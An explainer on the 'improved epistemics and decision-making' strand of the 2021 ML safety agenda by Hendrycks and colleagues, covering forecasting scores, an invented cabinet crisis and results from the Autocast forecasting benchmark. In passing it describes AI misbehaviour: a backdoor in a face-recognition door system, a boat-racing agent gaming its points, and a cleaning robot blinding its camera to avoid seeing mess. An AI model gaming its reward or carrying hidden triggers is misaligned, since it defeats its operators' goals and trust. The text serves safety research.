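# Improved epistemics in the 2021 machine learning safety agenda: forecasting and decision-making as safety research

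## What was the 2021 agenda for machine learning safety?

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) is a research agenda that lists open problems and suggests ways to attack each one. Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt wrote it for researchers in machine learning (ML), the branch of computing behind nearly all current AI, and posted the first version on 28 September 2021. Most of its twelve problems concern the behaviour of AI systems, such as how they handle strange inputs or how their operators can spot trouble. One instead concerns how institutions make decisions. The authors proposed ML tools to help political leaders and military command centres forecast events and notice considerations they had missed, because even a reliable system is dangerous when the institutions using it make bad decisions.

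### Models and benchmarks

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. Engineers write a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. They run the program on an example, measure how far the output is from the right answer, adjust each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many times. The program with its parameters then fixed is called a trained model. For example, an image classifier takes the pixels of a photograph and outputs a probability for each category in a set.

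A language model similarly takes a passage of text and gives a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. Picking one, adding it to the passage and running the model again produces writing. The best-known language model when the agenda appeared was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before. OpenAI had not set out to teach it arithmetic, but the larger versions could do it and the smaller ones could not. Such surprises worried Hendrycks and his co-authors because engineers cannot easily make a system safe if they do not know what it can do.

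Engineers can learn very little about how a model will behave by reading its parameters, so researchers test it. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers and an agreed way of scoring. ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories, dominated computer vision for most of the 2010s, and a model's score was the share of pictures it labelled correctly. Two laboratories can use a benchmark to tell whose method works better without contacting each other. A student can download one and have a result within days, and an improvement of a few points is enough for a paper.

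Benchmarks also turn vague worries into research topics. "Make image classifiers more reliable" is hard to act on. In 2019 Hendrycks and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich degraded ImageNet photographs with effects such as noise, blur and fog, and measured how far accuracy fell. This gave researchers a measure of reliability under bad conditions that they could compete to improve. Subjects without a metric are therefore at a disadvantage. In a later post, Hendrycks and a co-author listed the criticisms people make of research into the inner workings of models. One was that "progress in ML is driven by metrics" and that this research had none. Anyone who wanted ML researchers to work on political decision-making would have to find a way to measure progress on it.

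### Who wrote it, and for whom

Hendrycks was then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and Steinhardt was one of his advisers. Carlini worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and Schulman worked at OpenAI. By 2023 Hendrycks was director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" defines ML safety research as machine learning research that aims to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare, extreme events. This definition covers more than the properties of models, but the paper's agenda is narrower in practice. It was written mainly for technical researchers, so it sticks to empirical projects, and each problem has a short "Motivation" followed by "Directions" that a research group could start on immediately. The paper supports work on policy, privacy, fairness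 and ethics but leaves it to others. Towards the end, it points out that people don't ask for a "safe bridge" because they assume a bridge will be safe. The goal was for people to be able to assume the same of machine learning.

The paper deliberately gives extinction and similar catastrophes much less prominence than Hendrycks's other writing does. According to the later post by Hendrycks and his co-author, the paper was written for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. The post covers many of the same areas and gives that risk as the motive. Someone who read only the 2021 paper would therefore underestimate how much worries about catastrophe shaped the list, at least for its lead author.

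### The four areas

The agenda sorts its twelve problems into four areas.

| Area | Aim | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstand hazards | Rare and extreme events; adversarial attacks |
| Monitoring | Identify hazards | Detecting anomalies; making outputs represent what the model has learned; finding hidden functions |
| Alignment | Reduce hazards inherent in the model | Learning human values; turning values into action; gaming of proxies; clarifying values; unintended consequences |
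| Systemic safety | Reduce hazards in the model's surroundings | ML for cybersecurity; informed decision-making |

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a plain-language summary that shares the paper's title, Hendrycks (2023) uses a stop sign to illustrate robustness. The sign may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on a panel of lights, and a driving system that fails to recognise it could kill someone.

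Research on monitoring includes looking for ways to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. For example, an attacker could tamper with the training data of a face-recognition system that controls a building's door, so that the door opens for anyone wearing a specific pair of glasses. Ordinary tests would miss this backdoor because nobody in the test photographs wears those glasses.

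The agenda illustrates alignment with a boat-racing video game. Researchers trained a program to play it by rewarding points, assuming that points went with winning. The program got a high score while driving the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats, and it never finished the race. Points were a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the researchers wanted, and the program learned to score them without winning.

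Systemic safety covers cases where the model itself may have no flaws. For example, thieves might break into the ordinary computers that store a powerful model and copy it. A better model would not prevent the theft, but a better intrusion detector might, and machine learning can help build one. The paper's other example is decision-making by the institutions that steer AI systems.

In an appendix the authors compare the areas by way of a wet floor. They treat risk as a product of three factors:

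risk = how common the hazard is × how exposed people are to it × how much harm it does

A wet floor is a hazard to anyone who walks on it. A fan that dries the floor faster makes the hazard less common, and the authors class the fan as systemic safety. A warning sign reduces exposure by keeping people off the floor, which corresponds to monitoring. A young adult who slips is usually hurt less than an elderly person because their body is sturdier, and that sturdiness corresponds to robustness. The authors leave alignment out of the example and say only that it makes a system inherently less hazardous. A floor surface that stays rough when wet would be a natural example of alignment.

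The wet-floor example usefully shows that because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the risk, so in principle a fan can do as much good as a sturdier pedestrian. But it is slightly misleading as a guide to forecasting tools, because the fan acts directly on the hazard and a forecasting tool for a government works much less directly. The tool informs an official, who may not listen, and who then influences a decision that may not affect an AI system.

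Researchers in robustness, monitoring and alignment mostly attack, inspect or retrain a model, then measure the same model again. In systemic safety, they use machine learning as a tool and hope to improve something outside the model, such as the security of a computer network or the decisions of a government cabinet.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" argues for covering all four areas because each leaves gaps. Even if a model has perfectly good goals, an event unlike anything in its training data can cause it to fail, or an intruder can take over the software that runs it. The paper illustrates this with the Swiss cheese model from accident research, in which each layer of protection is a slice with holes and a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. It calls the drawing highly simplified. This is a fair argument for including work on a model's surroundings, but it doesn't establish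 how large the gaps in that work are or how much effort it deserves relative to the other areas.

### From "External" to "Systemic"

In the version of 28 September 2021, the fourth area was still called "External Safety". It was also the least advertised part of the paper. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), a preview for a wider readership, discussed robustness, monitoring and alignment, but gave External Safety only one sentence, which said that the full paper considered it too.

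The authors revised the paper four times, on 30 October and 25 December 2021 and on 29 April and 16 June 2022. During these revisions, "External Safety" became "Systemic Safety", which the final abstract describes as "reducing systemic hazards". The description of alignment changed from "steering ML systems" in the preview to "reducing inherent model hazards" in the final abstract. After that, the short definition of every area contained the word "hazards".

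The section under the new heading barely changed. Its main historical example is the Cold War, when misunderstanding and political turbulence brought nuclear-armed states close to catastrophe even though the weapons worked as designed. The lesson the paper draws is that "external safety issues" can make a technology unsafe. When Hendrycks retold the story in 2023, he kept the lesson but changed the term to "systemic issues". The wording seems to have changed while the view of what the area should contain stayed the same.

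ML Safety, a research community, also uses the new name, Systemic Safety, on its website, which is organized under the agenda's four headings. It lists three topics under Systemic Safety: "ML for Improved Epistemics", "ML for Improved Cyberdefense" and "Cooperative AI", which is work on getting AI systems to cooperate with people and with each other. The agenda mentioned cooperation only as something that might emerge as a research area.

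### What was new since 2016

The agenda had a well-known predecessor with two of the same authors. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, among them Schulman and Steinhardt, set out five problems about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design of an AI system. They illustrated all five with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

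- It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room (side effects).
- It might switch off its own camera so as to see no mess, if its reward depends on seeing none (reward hacking).
- It has to learn which objects people want to keep, although it can seldom ask them (scalable oversight).
- It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket while experimenting (safe exploration).
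- It might carry habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift, a change between the training conditions and the conditions of use).

Amodei and his co-authors supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but set those subjects aside to discuss accidents. They also thought talk of superintelligent machines tended to become speculative, and preferred problems people could run experiments on right away. The 2021 paper followed them closely in that respect.

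Much of the 2016 list reappears in recognisable form in the 2021 list. Distributional shift grew into a large part of robustness, reward hacking into the gaming of proxies, and side effects into unintended consequences. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks and his co-authors describe their list as a revised and expanded collection, written with five years of hindsight. The two additions they name are problems that had emerged with very large models, such as unplanned abilities, and risks in the setting where a model is used.

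The second addition broadens what counts as safety research. In 2016, every question about the cleaning robot concerned what the robot would do. The fourth area of the 2021 agenda adds questions about whether a stranger can break into the robot's controls and whether the people who send it out have thought properly about where they are sending it.

### Epistemics, forecasts and how to score them

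The agenda's heading for that last concern is "Improved Epistemics and Decision Making". AI safety researchers commonly use "epistemics" to mean how well people or institutions form accurate beliefs and judge evidence. For example, a ministry that reads only reports that flatter its minister has poor epistemics, even if its staff are clever.

Good epistemics is hard to measure in general, but forecasting is the part of it that can be scored. Judgmental forecasting means giving probabilities to future events by weighing varied evidence when past data are too scarce for a statistical model alone. An electricity company can predict tomorrow's demand from years of hourly records. But someone forecasting whether two governments will sign a ceasefire before the end of March has few comparable cases, and must weigh speeches, troop movements and guesses about motives to reach a probability, such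 as 70%.

A single outcome cannot show that a 70% forecast was wrong, because the forecast allows for the event not happening. But over many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The agenda also lists model calibration as part of monitoring, because an operator needs to know how far to trust a model's stated confidence.

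Calibration alone is too easy to achieve. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone pick a dry day. The usual remedy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

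The rain forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21. Suppose another forecaster says 80% on a third of the days and 5% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but gets a better average score, about 0.085, by distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

It also rewards honesty. If an event really has probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

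(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating. If the true probability is 70%, an honest forecaster has an expected score of 0.21. One who says 90% to sound decisive has an expected score of 0.25, no better than if they had said 50%.

The second term does not depend on the forecast. It is largest, at 0.25, when the event's true probability is 50%, and it approaches zero as the outcome becomes nearly certain, falling below 0.05 at 95%. A forecaster who answers easy questions will therefore get a better Brier score than a more skilful one who answers hard questions. Comparing two forecasters, human or machine, means little unless both answered the same set with the same time left before the questions resolved.

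## What did the agenda ask machine learning to do for decision-makers?

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* proposes using machine learning to help decision-makers in two ways: forecasting events and raising considerations they have missed. The proposals take up only four paragraphs, in Section 5.2.

### From reliable models to better decisions

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Institutions such as governments and armed forces may direct the most powerful future ML systems.
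2. Even a reliable system is unsafe if the institution directing it decides badly.
3. The most pivotal decisions come during crises, and future crises may be as risky as those of the Cold War because countries are turning ML into weapons.
4. Researchers should therefore build tools that help decision-makers in uncertain, fast-moving situations.

The Cold War is good evidence that a technology can work as designed and still bring the world close to disaster, but weaker evidence that better tools would have helped. A good forecast might correct a misunderstanding, such as a leader's false belief that a rival is about to attack. It would help much less with political turbulence, such as a collapsing government or a general who wants a war. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" doesn't examine whether a better forecast would have changed what people did in any particular close call.

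Hendrycks put the problem more bluntly in notes published on 20 October 2021 in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. He wanted to avoid decisions based on "unreliable gut reactions during a time of crisis". Forecasts would have to be fast to help with this, since a leader with six hours to decide will fall back on instinct if the forecast takes three days. Hendrycks also described the agenda's fourth area as technical research for reducing governance risks, which would give people who worried mainly about global turbulence something technical to work on.

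### Forecasting events and effects

Governments and militaries already rely on human forecasts, and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" noted that some of these forecasts were starting to incorporate ML. It cited a 2021 announcement about the third "Global Information Dominance Experiment", led by US Northern Command and NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" discussed forecasting events over the next few months or years, in areas such as geopolitics, epidemics and industry. Such forecasting means combining information from many unstructured sources and revising the forecast as new information comes in. The paper suggested that ML systems might make more accurate predictions than people because they could take in more information, work faster, stay nonpartisan and consider several perspectives. The claim about speed is the safest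 of these. Nonpartisanship is more doubtful, since a model that learns from what people write can also learn their political slant.

The agenda suggested testing such a system by giving it only data from before a pivotal historical event and asking it to predict the event. This method, called retrodiction, lets researchers check predictions without waiting for the outcome. For example, they could give a model nothing dated after 30 June 1914 and ask for the probability that Britain would be at war by the end of August.

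But a test made up only of pivotal events would reward a model that always predicts disaster. It would also have to include the many crises that fizzled out, and then the numbers become awkward. Suppose that a certain kind of crisis leads to war 2% of the time. One forecaster says 2% every time and another says 0%. By the formula for the Brier score, the expected gap between them is

(0 − 0.02)² = 0.0004

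The expected gap between the two scores is tiny, although a minister who thinks war is impossible may act very differently from one who thinks it has a one in fifty chance. On a single question, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 0.0056, fourteen times the expected gap. Nearly 800 independent crises would be needed for the expected gap to be twice the noise, and there have not been that many comparable crises.

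In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside revisited the problem areas in the post that gives existential risk as the motive. They listed the related criticism that a forecasting benchmark would have to span decades of data to measure how well a system predicts rare, extreme events. They thought this would take substantial engineering effort. More engineering can add questions, but it can't increase the number of extreme events, such as world wars, in the historical record.

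A caption in the 2021 paper describes the job as forecasting "events and effects", but the text discusses only events. Decision-makers need to know about both. A prime minister wants to know how likely war is, and also whether sending the navy would make it more likely. The second question requires a conditional forecast, which gives one probability if something happens and another if it doesn't. The paper recommends conditional forecasts in its section on monitoring, with the example of a model that gives event A a 60% chance if event B occurs and a 25% chance otherwise. It doesn't apply them to decision-making, where they would probably be most useful.

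Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because once the prime minister has sent the navy, nobody can find out what would have happened if the ships had stayed in port.

### Raising crucial considerations

A forecasting system answers a question that someone has already thought to ask. Hendrycks and his co-authors also proposed a system that suggests which questions to ask. They hoped ML could identify crucial considerations, which are factors or questions that could change a decision if someone raised them, including new sources of risk and ways to reduce them.

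The agenda described a system that would begin by supplying similar past situations and relevant statistics, such as base rates (how often events of a given kind have happened). Eventually it might list the people a decision affects, propose ways to measure success, brainstorm options and note their trade-offs. The argument for using ML is that a model can learn from far more history than any one official remembers.

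"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" proposes no test for the decision-making half of this strand, which is a serious omission in a paper for researchers who work by measuring things. Forecasting can be tested on past events whose outcomes are known, but there is no comparable record of the questions a cabinet should have asked. Counting good suggestions wouldn't be enough either, because a system that listed two hundred considerations might include the vital one and still be useless to people who have to decide quickly.

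In its neighbouring section on cybersecurity, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" suggests judging systems that warn of attacks by how early they warn, how many false alarms they raise, how many attacks they miss and how well they explain their warnings. Similar measures might work here, but someone would first have to decide which considerations had been crucial.

### An invented crisis

Suppose a patrol drone from a neighbouring country fires on a coastguard boat and kills three sailors. ML software controls the neighbour's drones. The cabinet has until morning to choose between bombing the drone base and demanding an apology.

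The forecasting tool first gives a 20% chance that the neighbour will attack within thirty days. This is nearly useless to the cabinet, because it already contains a guess about what the cabinet will do. When ministers ask for conditional forecasts, the tool puts the chance of an attack at 35% if they bomb the base and 10% if they demand an apology. It had assumed a 40% chance of bombing:

0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%

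The ministers can now compare their two options, and demanding an apology looks better.

The considerations tool generates the question of whether anybody ordered the drone to fire. It lists two relevant facts: the neighbour installed new drone software last week, and malfunctions caused seven of the eleven similar incidents on record. It also lists a fact nobody had thought of, that the cabinet's own drones use software from the same supplier. The tool then generates another option, a quiet request that both countries ground their drones for 48 hours while engineers examine the logs. The ministers enter this option into the forecasting tool, which estimates a 4% chance of an attack.

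The agenda presents the two proposals separately, but they work better together. The cabinet would have needed the considerations tool to find a promising alternative to bombing or apologizing, and the forecasting tool to estimate how risky that alternative was.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* warns that forecasting tools need careful use to prevent over-reliance, and careful presentation so that they don't encourage users to take risks. On over-reliance, it cites a 2000 article by James Hedlund on risk compensation, which is people's tendency to behave less carefully when they feel protected. For example, a driver with better brakes may drive faster. In the invented crisis, a minister who hears "4%" might feel safe enough to add a public ultimatum, even though the 4% applied only to a quiet request.

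The warning about risk-taking cites a 2013 paper by Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock on the difference between "binary prediction" and "true exposure". A yes-or-no forecast covers whether an attack happens and leaves out how bad it would be. Suppose that an attack after the bombing would be a single raid that kills 20 people. An attack after the demand for an apology would come later, once the neighbour had moved its missiles into range, and would kill 2,000. The expected deaths from an attack are then

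- 0.35 × 20 = 7 if the cabinet bombs the base
- 0.10 × 2,000 = 200 if it demands an apology

The option with a 10% chance of an attack has a far higher expected death toll from an attack than the option with a 35% chance. A screen that showed ministers only those two percentages would hide the difference in expected deaths.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" covers both cautions in one sentence and suggests no research on either. It could have proposed, for example, giving officials in a war game the same forecasts in different formats and comparing their decisions. Its section on monitoring does raise the general problem, warning that people who can't tell when to trust a model may defer to it too much.

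Hendrycks and Woodside later listed a stronger objection from Taleb's *Antifragile*, that relying on forecasts makes people more vulnerable to extreme events and gives them a false sense of security. If Taleb is right, a better display won't fix the problem, and a government should prepare to survive surprises instead of trying to predict them. The considerations tool partly answers this objection because it is meant to look for risks that nobody has identified yet, but it could also make ministers feel that every risk has now been found.

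### Leaders and command centres

The paper names its intended users as political leaders and command and control centres, where military commanders direct their forces. Its opening lines also list command centres among the high-stakes settings where unsafe ML may cost lives. The paper doesn't discuss the tension between warning about ML in these centres and proposing to use it there. A forecasting model in a command centre is itself an ML system, so it may have the weaknesses that the rest of the paper describes, such as overconfidence and poor handling of unusual events.

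Section 5.2 does not include ordinary citizens among the users, and it does not discuss elections, citizens' assemblies or public debate. People now also use "collective decision-making" for AI tools that help large groups of the public deliberate, but this is a later and broader reading of the strand. The design problems are quite different, because a system that advises a cabinet serves a few people who have secret information and perhaps a few hours, while a tool for public deliberation might help thousands of people look for common ground over several weeks.

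### How the authors ranked the strand

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" introduced the decision-making work as "a speculative approach", meaning that the proposed remedy was uncertain. The paper also used the word "speculative" in its section on cybersecurity, but there it meant that nobody knew how severe automated attacks would become.

Hendrycks's blog preview didn't describe any of this work, and inclusion in the agenda wasn't a strong endorsement, because Hendrycks and his coauthors tried to include most research directions. They did so in response to conflicting advice on the draft. In his newsletter notes, Hendrycks recalled that well-informed researchers often disagreed, with some calling problems in the alignment section unimportant and others calling the same problems critical.

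An appendix to the agenda gives a more detailed picture of where the strand stood. In one table, the authors mark which of four kinds of risk each problem directly reduces, using categories they adapted from a US Department of Defense framework:

- risks to the reliability of an individual ML system
- risks to an organisation's ability to operate such a system safely
- risks to the ability of institutions and society to act in an informed and prudent way
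- future versions of all of these

Decision-making has a mark for everything except the individual ML system. Of the other eleven problems, only learning human values and clarifying them also lack a mark for the individual system. The five problems in robustness and monitoring all have that mark, but none has one for institutions and society. The agenda anticipated that this would change as institutions came to depend on ML, but held that, at the time, progress in robustness or monitoring would not directly help institutions act more prudently.

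Another table covers five types of hazard. It marks better decision-making as helpful for four of them: hazards that people know about but don't fully understand, hazards that nobody has identified, hazards that emerge only as a system grows, and rare extreme events. It leaves the fifth, adversaries and deception, blank. That seems right, and if anything generous, because a hostile state would have every reason to plant false reports where its rival's forecasting system would read them, so the tool could become a new target.

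The authors also scored every problem from one to three dots on importance, neglectedness and tractability, three factors that people often use to judge where an extra researcher would do the most good. The dots have these meanings:

| Dots | Importance: what progress would do | Neglectedness: how much research exists | Tractability: what effort would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reduce risks of catastrophes | One of the ten most researched topics at leading conferences | Little for now, because of conceptual obstacles or a need for far more advanced ML |
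| 2 | Directly reduce risks from potential permanent catastrophes | Some attention at leading ML conferences, or well-studied neighbouring problems | Reliable, continual progress |
| 3 | Directly reduce risks from more plausible permanent catastrophes | Few related papers at leading ML conferences | Large gains, some of them obvious and easy |

Hendrycks explained in the newsletter that "permanent catastrophe" was partly a euphemism for existential risk, so the importance column is largely a judgement about that risk.

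Decision-making got two dots for each factor. Each cell in the next table lists the agenda's score first, then the score from the 2022 post by Hendrycks and Woodside.

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making and epistemics | 2 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 2 |
| Adversarial robustness | 2 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 |
| Cybersecurity | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |

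Anomaly detection (spotting inputs or events unlike those a model was trained for) and cybersecurity each scored at least as well as decision-making on every factor in the agenda, and better on two. A newcomer who went by the scores alone would therefore not have chosen decision-making.

More surprisingly, the paper's scores favored decision-making over adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to fool a model. The two tied on importance and tractability, but adversarial robustness scored lower on neglectedness because it was already one of the most popular topics in the field. By these scores, an extra researcher would have done more good working on decision-making than on adversarial robustness.

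These scores support only tentative conclusions. The paper calls them a rough sketch, gives no reasons for individual scores, and warns that neglected problems would soon become overcrowded if everyone followed the same ranking.

### The 2022 restatement

In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside discussed the area under a new heading, "ML for Improving Epistemics". They called it "tentative" because it would be less useful for safety if research on it inevitably sped up general AI capabilities. They described its purpose as improving political leaders' judgement and no longer mentioned command centres.

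Their main concern was still crises in which tempers are high and leaders decide by instinct, and they now gave the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example. They also added motives missing from the 2021 version, including protection against highly persuasive AI. They didn't explain how this protection would work. Perhaps if propaganda had convinced a leader that an attack was coming, the leader could check this belief against a forecasting system with a good record. But the leader would then be relying on another AI system, which might also be persuasive and wrong.

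Another new motive is to discourage hasty deployment of AI. A company or government may rush out an AI system because it overestimates its rivals' progress, and better forecasts of that progress could remove this reason for haste. This is a stronger case for the strand than the analogy with nuclear weapons, because it directly concerns decisions about deploying AI.

The post also proposed using the tools to find inconsistencies in a leader's thinking. For example, a president might say that sanctions never work while counting on them to end a war. The only existing research Hendrycks and Woodside mentioned was on benchmarks they were helping to develop for forecasting geopolitical events. That work led to Autocast.

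*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) raised neglectedness from two dots to three, on the grounds that few people cared about superforecasting, the practice of unusually accurate human forecasters, and even fewer cared about using ML for it. The higher score probably doesn't reflect a change in the field, since the agenda's last revision, from the same month (June 2022), still had two dots. The new heading may explain the difference, because many people study informed decision-making in general.

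The other two scores seem high by the agenda's definitions. Hendrycks and Woodside kept two dots for tractability but wrote that the work was "fairly outside the capabilities of current models", which is close to the agenda's description of a one-dot problem. They also kept two dots for importance, while saying that better epistemics would not by itself solve any fundamental problem in AI safety. The agenda reserves two dots for problems where progress *directly* reduces the risk of permanent catastrophe, but a forecast reduces that risk only if a leader reads it, believes it and acts on it.

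In the 2022 ratings, decision-making scores higher than anomaly detection on neglectedness, the same on tractability and lower on importance. It still doesn't score higher than cybersecurity on any factor. Hendrycks and Woodside also rated three alignment problems as more important than decision-making and equally neglected and tractable: making models honest, making them averse to gaining power, and getting them to act morally.

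Hendrycks's 2023 summary, also titled *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, omits almost all of these proposals. It lists example projects for robustness, monitoring and alignment, but none for systemic safety. In the paragraph on decision-making, Hendrycks repeats the Cold War argument and suggests that ML might help institutions make more informed decisions, but he doesn't mention forecasting or crucial considerations.

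## How did the first forecasting benchmark work, and what did it find?

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced Autocast, a benchmark for measuring how well language models can forecast. It contains thousands of questions from human forecasting tournaments and an archive of news sorted by date. The benchmark came directly out of the epistemics strand of the 2021 agenda. Hendrycks and Steinhardt were among the paper's ten authors, and the paper cites the agenda for the idea that better forecasts could make machine learning safer. The best model answered 65.4% of true/false questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and 92.4% for the combined forecast of the human participants.

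A dataset called ForecastQA had appeared the year before, but crowdworkers with no forecasting experience had written its questions. Many were ambiguous or made no sense. For example, one question was how many people "the Representative of an internet" would speak to by September 2019.

### Questions from forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for future events, revise them as news comes in, and receive a score once the outcome is known. Zou and colleagues collected all 6,707 available questions from the public tournaments Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell. Most of the questions had detailed rules for deciding the answer.

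Some questions are true/false, such as whether a Tesla would demonstrate full autonomy before the end of 2021. Others are multiple-choice, such as how many vacancies would arise on the US Supreme Court that year. The rest have a number or a date as the answer, such as Vladimir Putin's approval rating three months after a potential invasion of Ukraine, which was 83%. Politics is the largest category, at 31% of the questions.

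Each question also comes with the history of its crowd forecast, which combines the forecasts of many participants. On Metaculus, this was a median that gave more weight to recent predictions. Researchers could use this history to compare a model with people who forecast before anyone knew the answer. ForecastQA had no such history, and its human forecasts came after the events.

Nearly half the questions had no answer yet, and some concerned events decades away. That left 2,815 resolved questions for training and 907 for testing. If most true/false questions had resolved "no", a model could have scored well by always predicting "no", so Zou and colleagues balanced them with negated versions, which they wrote using GPT-3 and checked by hand. The negations raised the number of test items to 1,292, but only about 390 of the true/false questions were distinct.

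### Keeping the future out

All the test questions were about events that had already happened, so Autocast relies on retrodiction. This kind of test works poorly for people because hindsight affects their estimates. Nobody today can judge how likely the Soviet Union's collapse looked in 1980 without being influenced by knowing that it collapsed. The test can work for a model if its developers train it only on text written before the events in question.

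The main danger is leakage, which is information from after the forecast date reaching the system under test. A model that has read about the result can look like a brilliant forecaster when it is only remembering. Leakage can happen in several ways:

- **Training text.** Mathias Kirk Bonde had tried GPT-3 on Metaculus questions without filtering them by date, so some of the answers would have been in its training data.
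- **Practice questions.** Suppose the test asks whether Trump will win the 2020 election, and the model has practised on a later question about whether President Biden will pass a stimulus. The later question gives away the winner.
- **News.** A search for articles about an election might return a report of the result.

Zou and colleagues took precautions against all of these. Their main language model, Google's T5, was trained on text from before 2020. They used questions that had closed or resolved before 11 May 2021 for training and later ones for testing. They also supplied more than 200 gigabytes of news from 2016 to mid-2022, taken from the public web archive Common Crawl. For each question, a model could search only the articles published before the question closed or resolved.

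These precautions seem good enough for the models in the paper, although publishers sometimes edit articles after publication, which a filter by date would miss. A bigger problem is that text from 2023 may contain the answer to every question in the test, so the benchmark can't fairly test later, better models trained on that text. A retrodiction benchmark needs a steady supply of new questions to remain useful.

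### How the models read the news

Zou and colleagues first trained T5 on past questions without giving it any news. They then built two systems that could look up articles. The simpler one, FiD Static, would handle the Tesla question like this:

1. A search program called BM25 looks for articles that share words with the question. Rare words count for more, so "Tesla" matters more than "car".
2. Another model reads the question alongside each promising article and ranks the articles again. The system keeps the best ten.
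3. One half of T5, the encoder, converts the question and the opening of each article into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
4. The other half, the decoder, uses the lists from all ten articles together to produce an answer.

The other system, FiD Temporal, makes a new forecast every day, more like a human forecaster following a story. It takes the best article from each day the question is open and passes the encoded articles in date order to GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3, which makes the forecasts.

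During training, GPT-2's target for each day was the average of that day's crowd forecast and the final outcome. If the crowd gave an event a 60% chance on Monday and the event later happened, the target for Monday was

(0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8

A model can learn from daily changes in the crowd's forecast how much a particular piece of news should move a forecast, whereas the outcome shows only whether the event happened.

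### What the models scored

The table gives results for the largest version of each system. Numerical error is the distance between the prediction and the answer, as a percentage of the question's allowed range, so lower is better.

| Forecaster | True/false correct | Multiple-choice correct | Numerical error | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human crowd | 92.4% | 81.0% | 8.5% | 82.5 |
| FiD Static | 65.4% | 35.8% | 19.9% | 40.6 |
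| FiD Temporal | 62.9% | 36.9% | 19.5% | 40.1 |
| T5 without news | 60.0% | 26.8% | 21.9% | 32.5 |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 22.1% | 34.5% | 18.8 |

The combined score adds the two percentages of correct answers, subtracts the numerical error and halves the result. For FiD Static, this is

(65.4 + 35.8 − 19.9)/2 ≈ 40.6

A perfect forecaster would score 100. FiD Static had covered about a third of the distance between guessing and the crowd.

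Access to news clearly improved scores, and a larger model helped mainly when it had news articles to use. FiD Static's combined score rose from 33.5 with 0.2 billion parameters to 40.6 with 2.8 billion, while T5 without news stayed between 32 and 34 at every size. One likely reason is that a larger model makes better use of articles, but extra size can't supply information about 2021 if all the training text is older.

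Small differences in the table could be due to chance. The test had about 390 distinct true/false questions, so a score near 65% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. That isn't precise enough to establish which of the two news-reading systems was better, but the 27-point gap between FiD Static and the crowd is far too large to be chance.

But this result came from small models, the largest of which had 4.3 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. Zou and colleagues used GPT-3 to negate questions but didn't report how well it forecast. Later systems did much better, so the 2022 scores are mainly of historical interest.

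The crowd's 92.4% comes from its last forecast before each question closed, when much of the uncertainty had often gone. Whether a treaty will be signed by 31 December is usually much easier to predict on 30 December than in June. Among questions open for at least two months, both the crowd and the models became more accurate as the resolution date approached.

The models could also read late news, so the timing doesn't obviously favour the humans, but it makes the main scores less relevant to the agenda's purpose. A cabinet trying to prevent a war needs a good forecast while it still has time to act, but a system could do well on Autocast by following stories closely in their final days.

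### What accuracy hides

Accuracy treats a probability as a yes or no. A forecaster who gives a war a 1% chance and one who gives it a 40% chance both count as answering "no", and if war breaks out they are equally wrong. The Brier score, where lower is better, distinguishes them. If the war happens, the forecaster who said 1% scores 0.98 and the one who said 40% scores 0.36. If it doesn't, they score 0.0001 and 0.16.

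Zou and colleagues reported calibration errors for the true/false and multiple-choice questions in an appendix, but they did not report Brier scores. To calculate the errors, they put forecasts into groups of 50 and compared the stated probabilities in each group with how often the forecasts were right. The crowd's error was 8%, and the largest FiD Static model's was 40%.

An error of 40% is very bad. FiD Static answered about 60% of these questions correctly, so its error would have been roughly 40% if it had been certain of every answer. With that much confidence, its Brier score on the true/false questions would have been about 0.35, worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50% every time. A minister would then have been better off assuming 50% on those questions than using the system's probabilities, even though its answers were right more often than chance.

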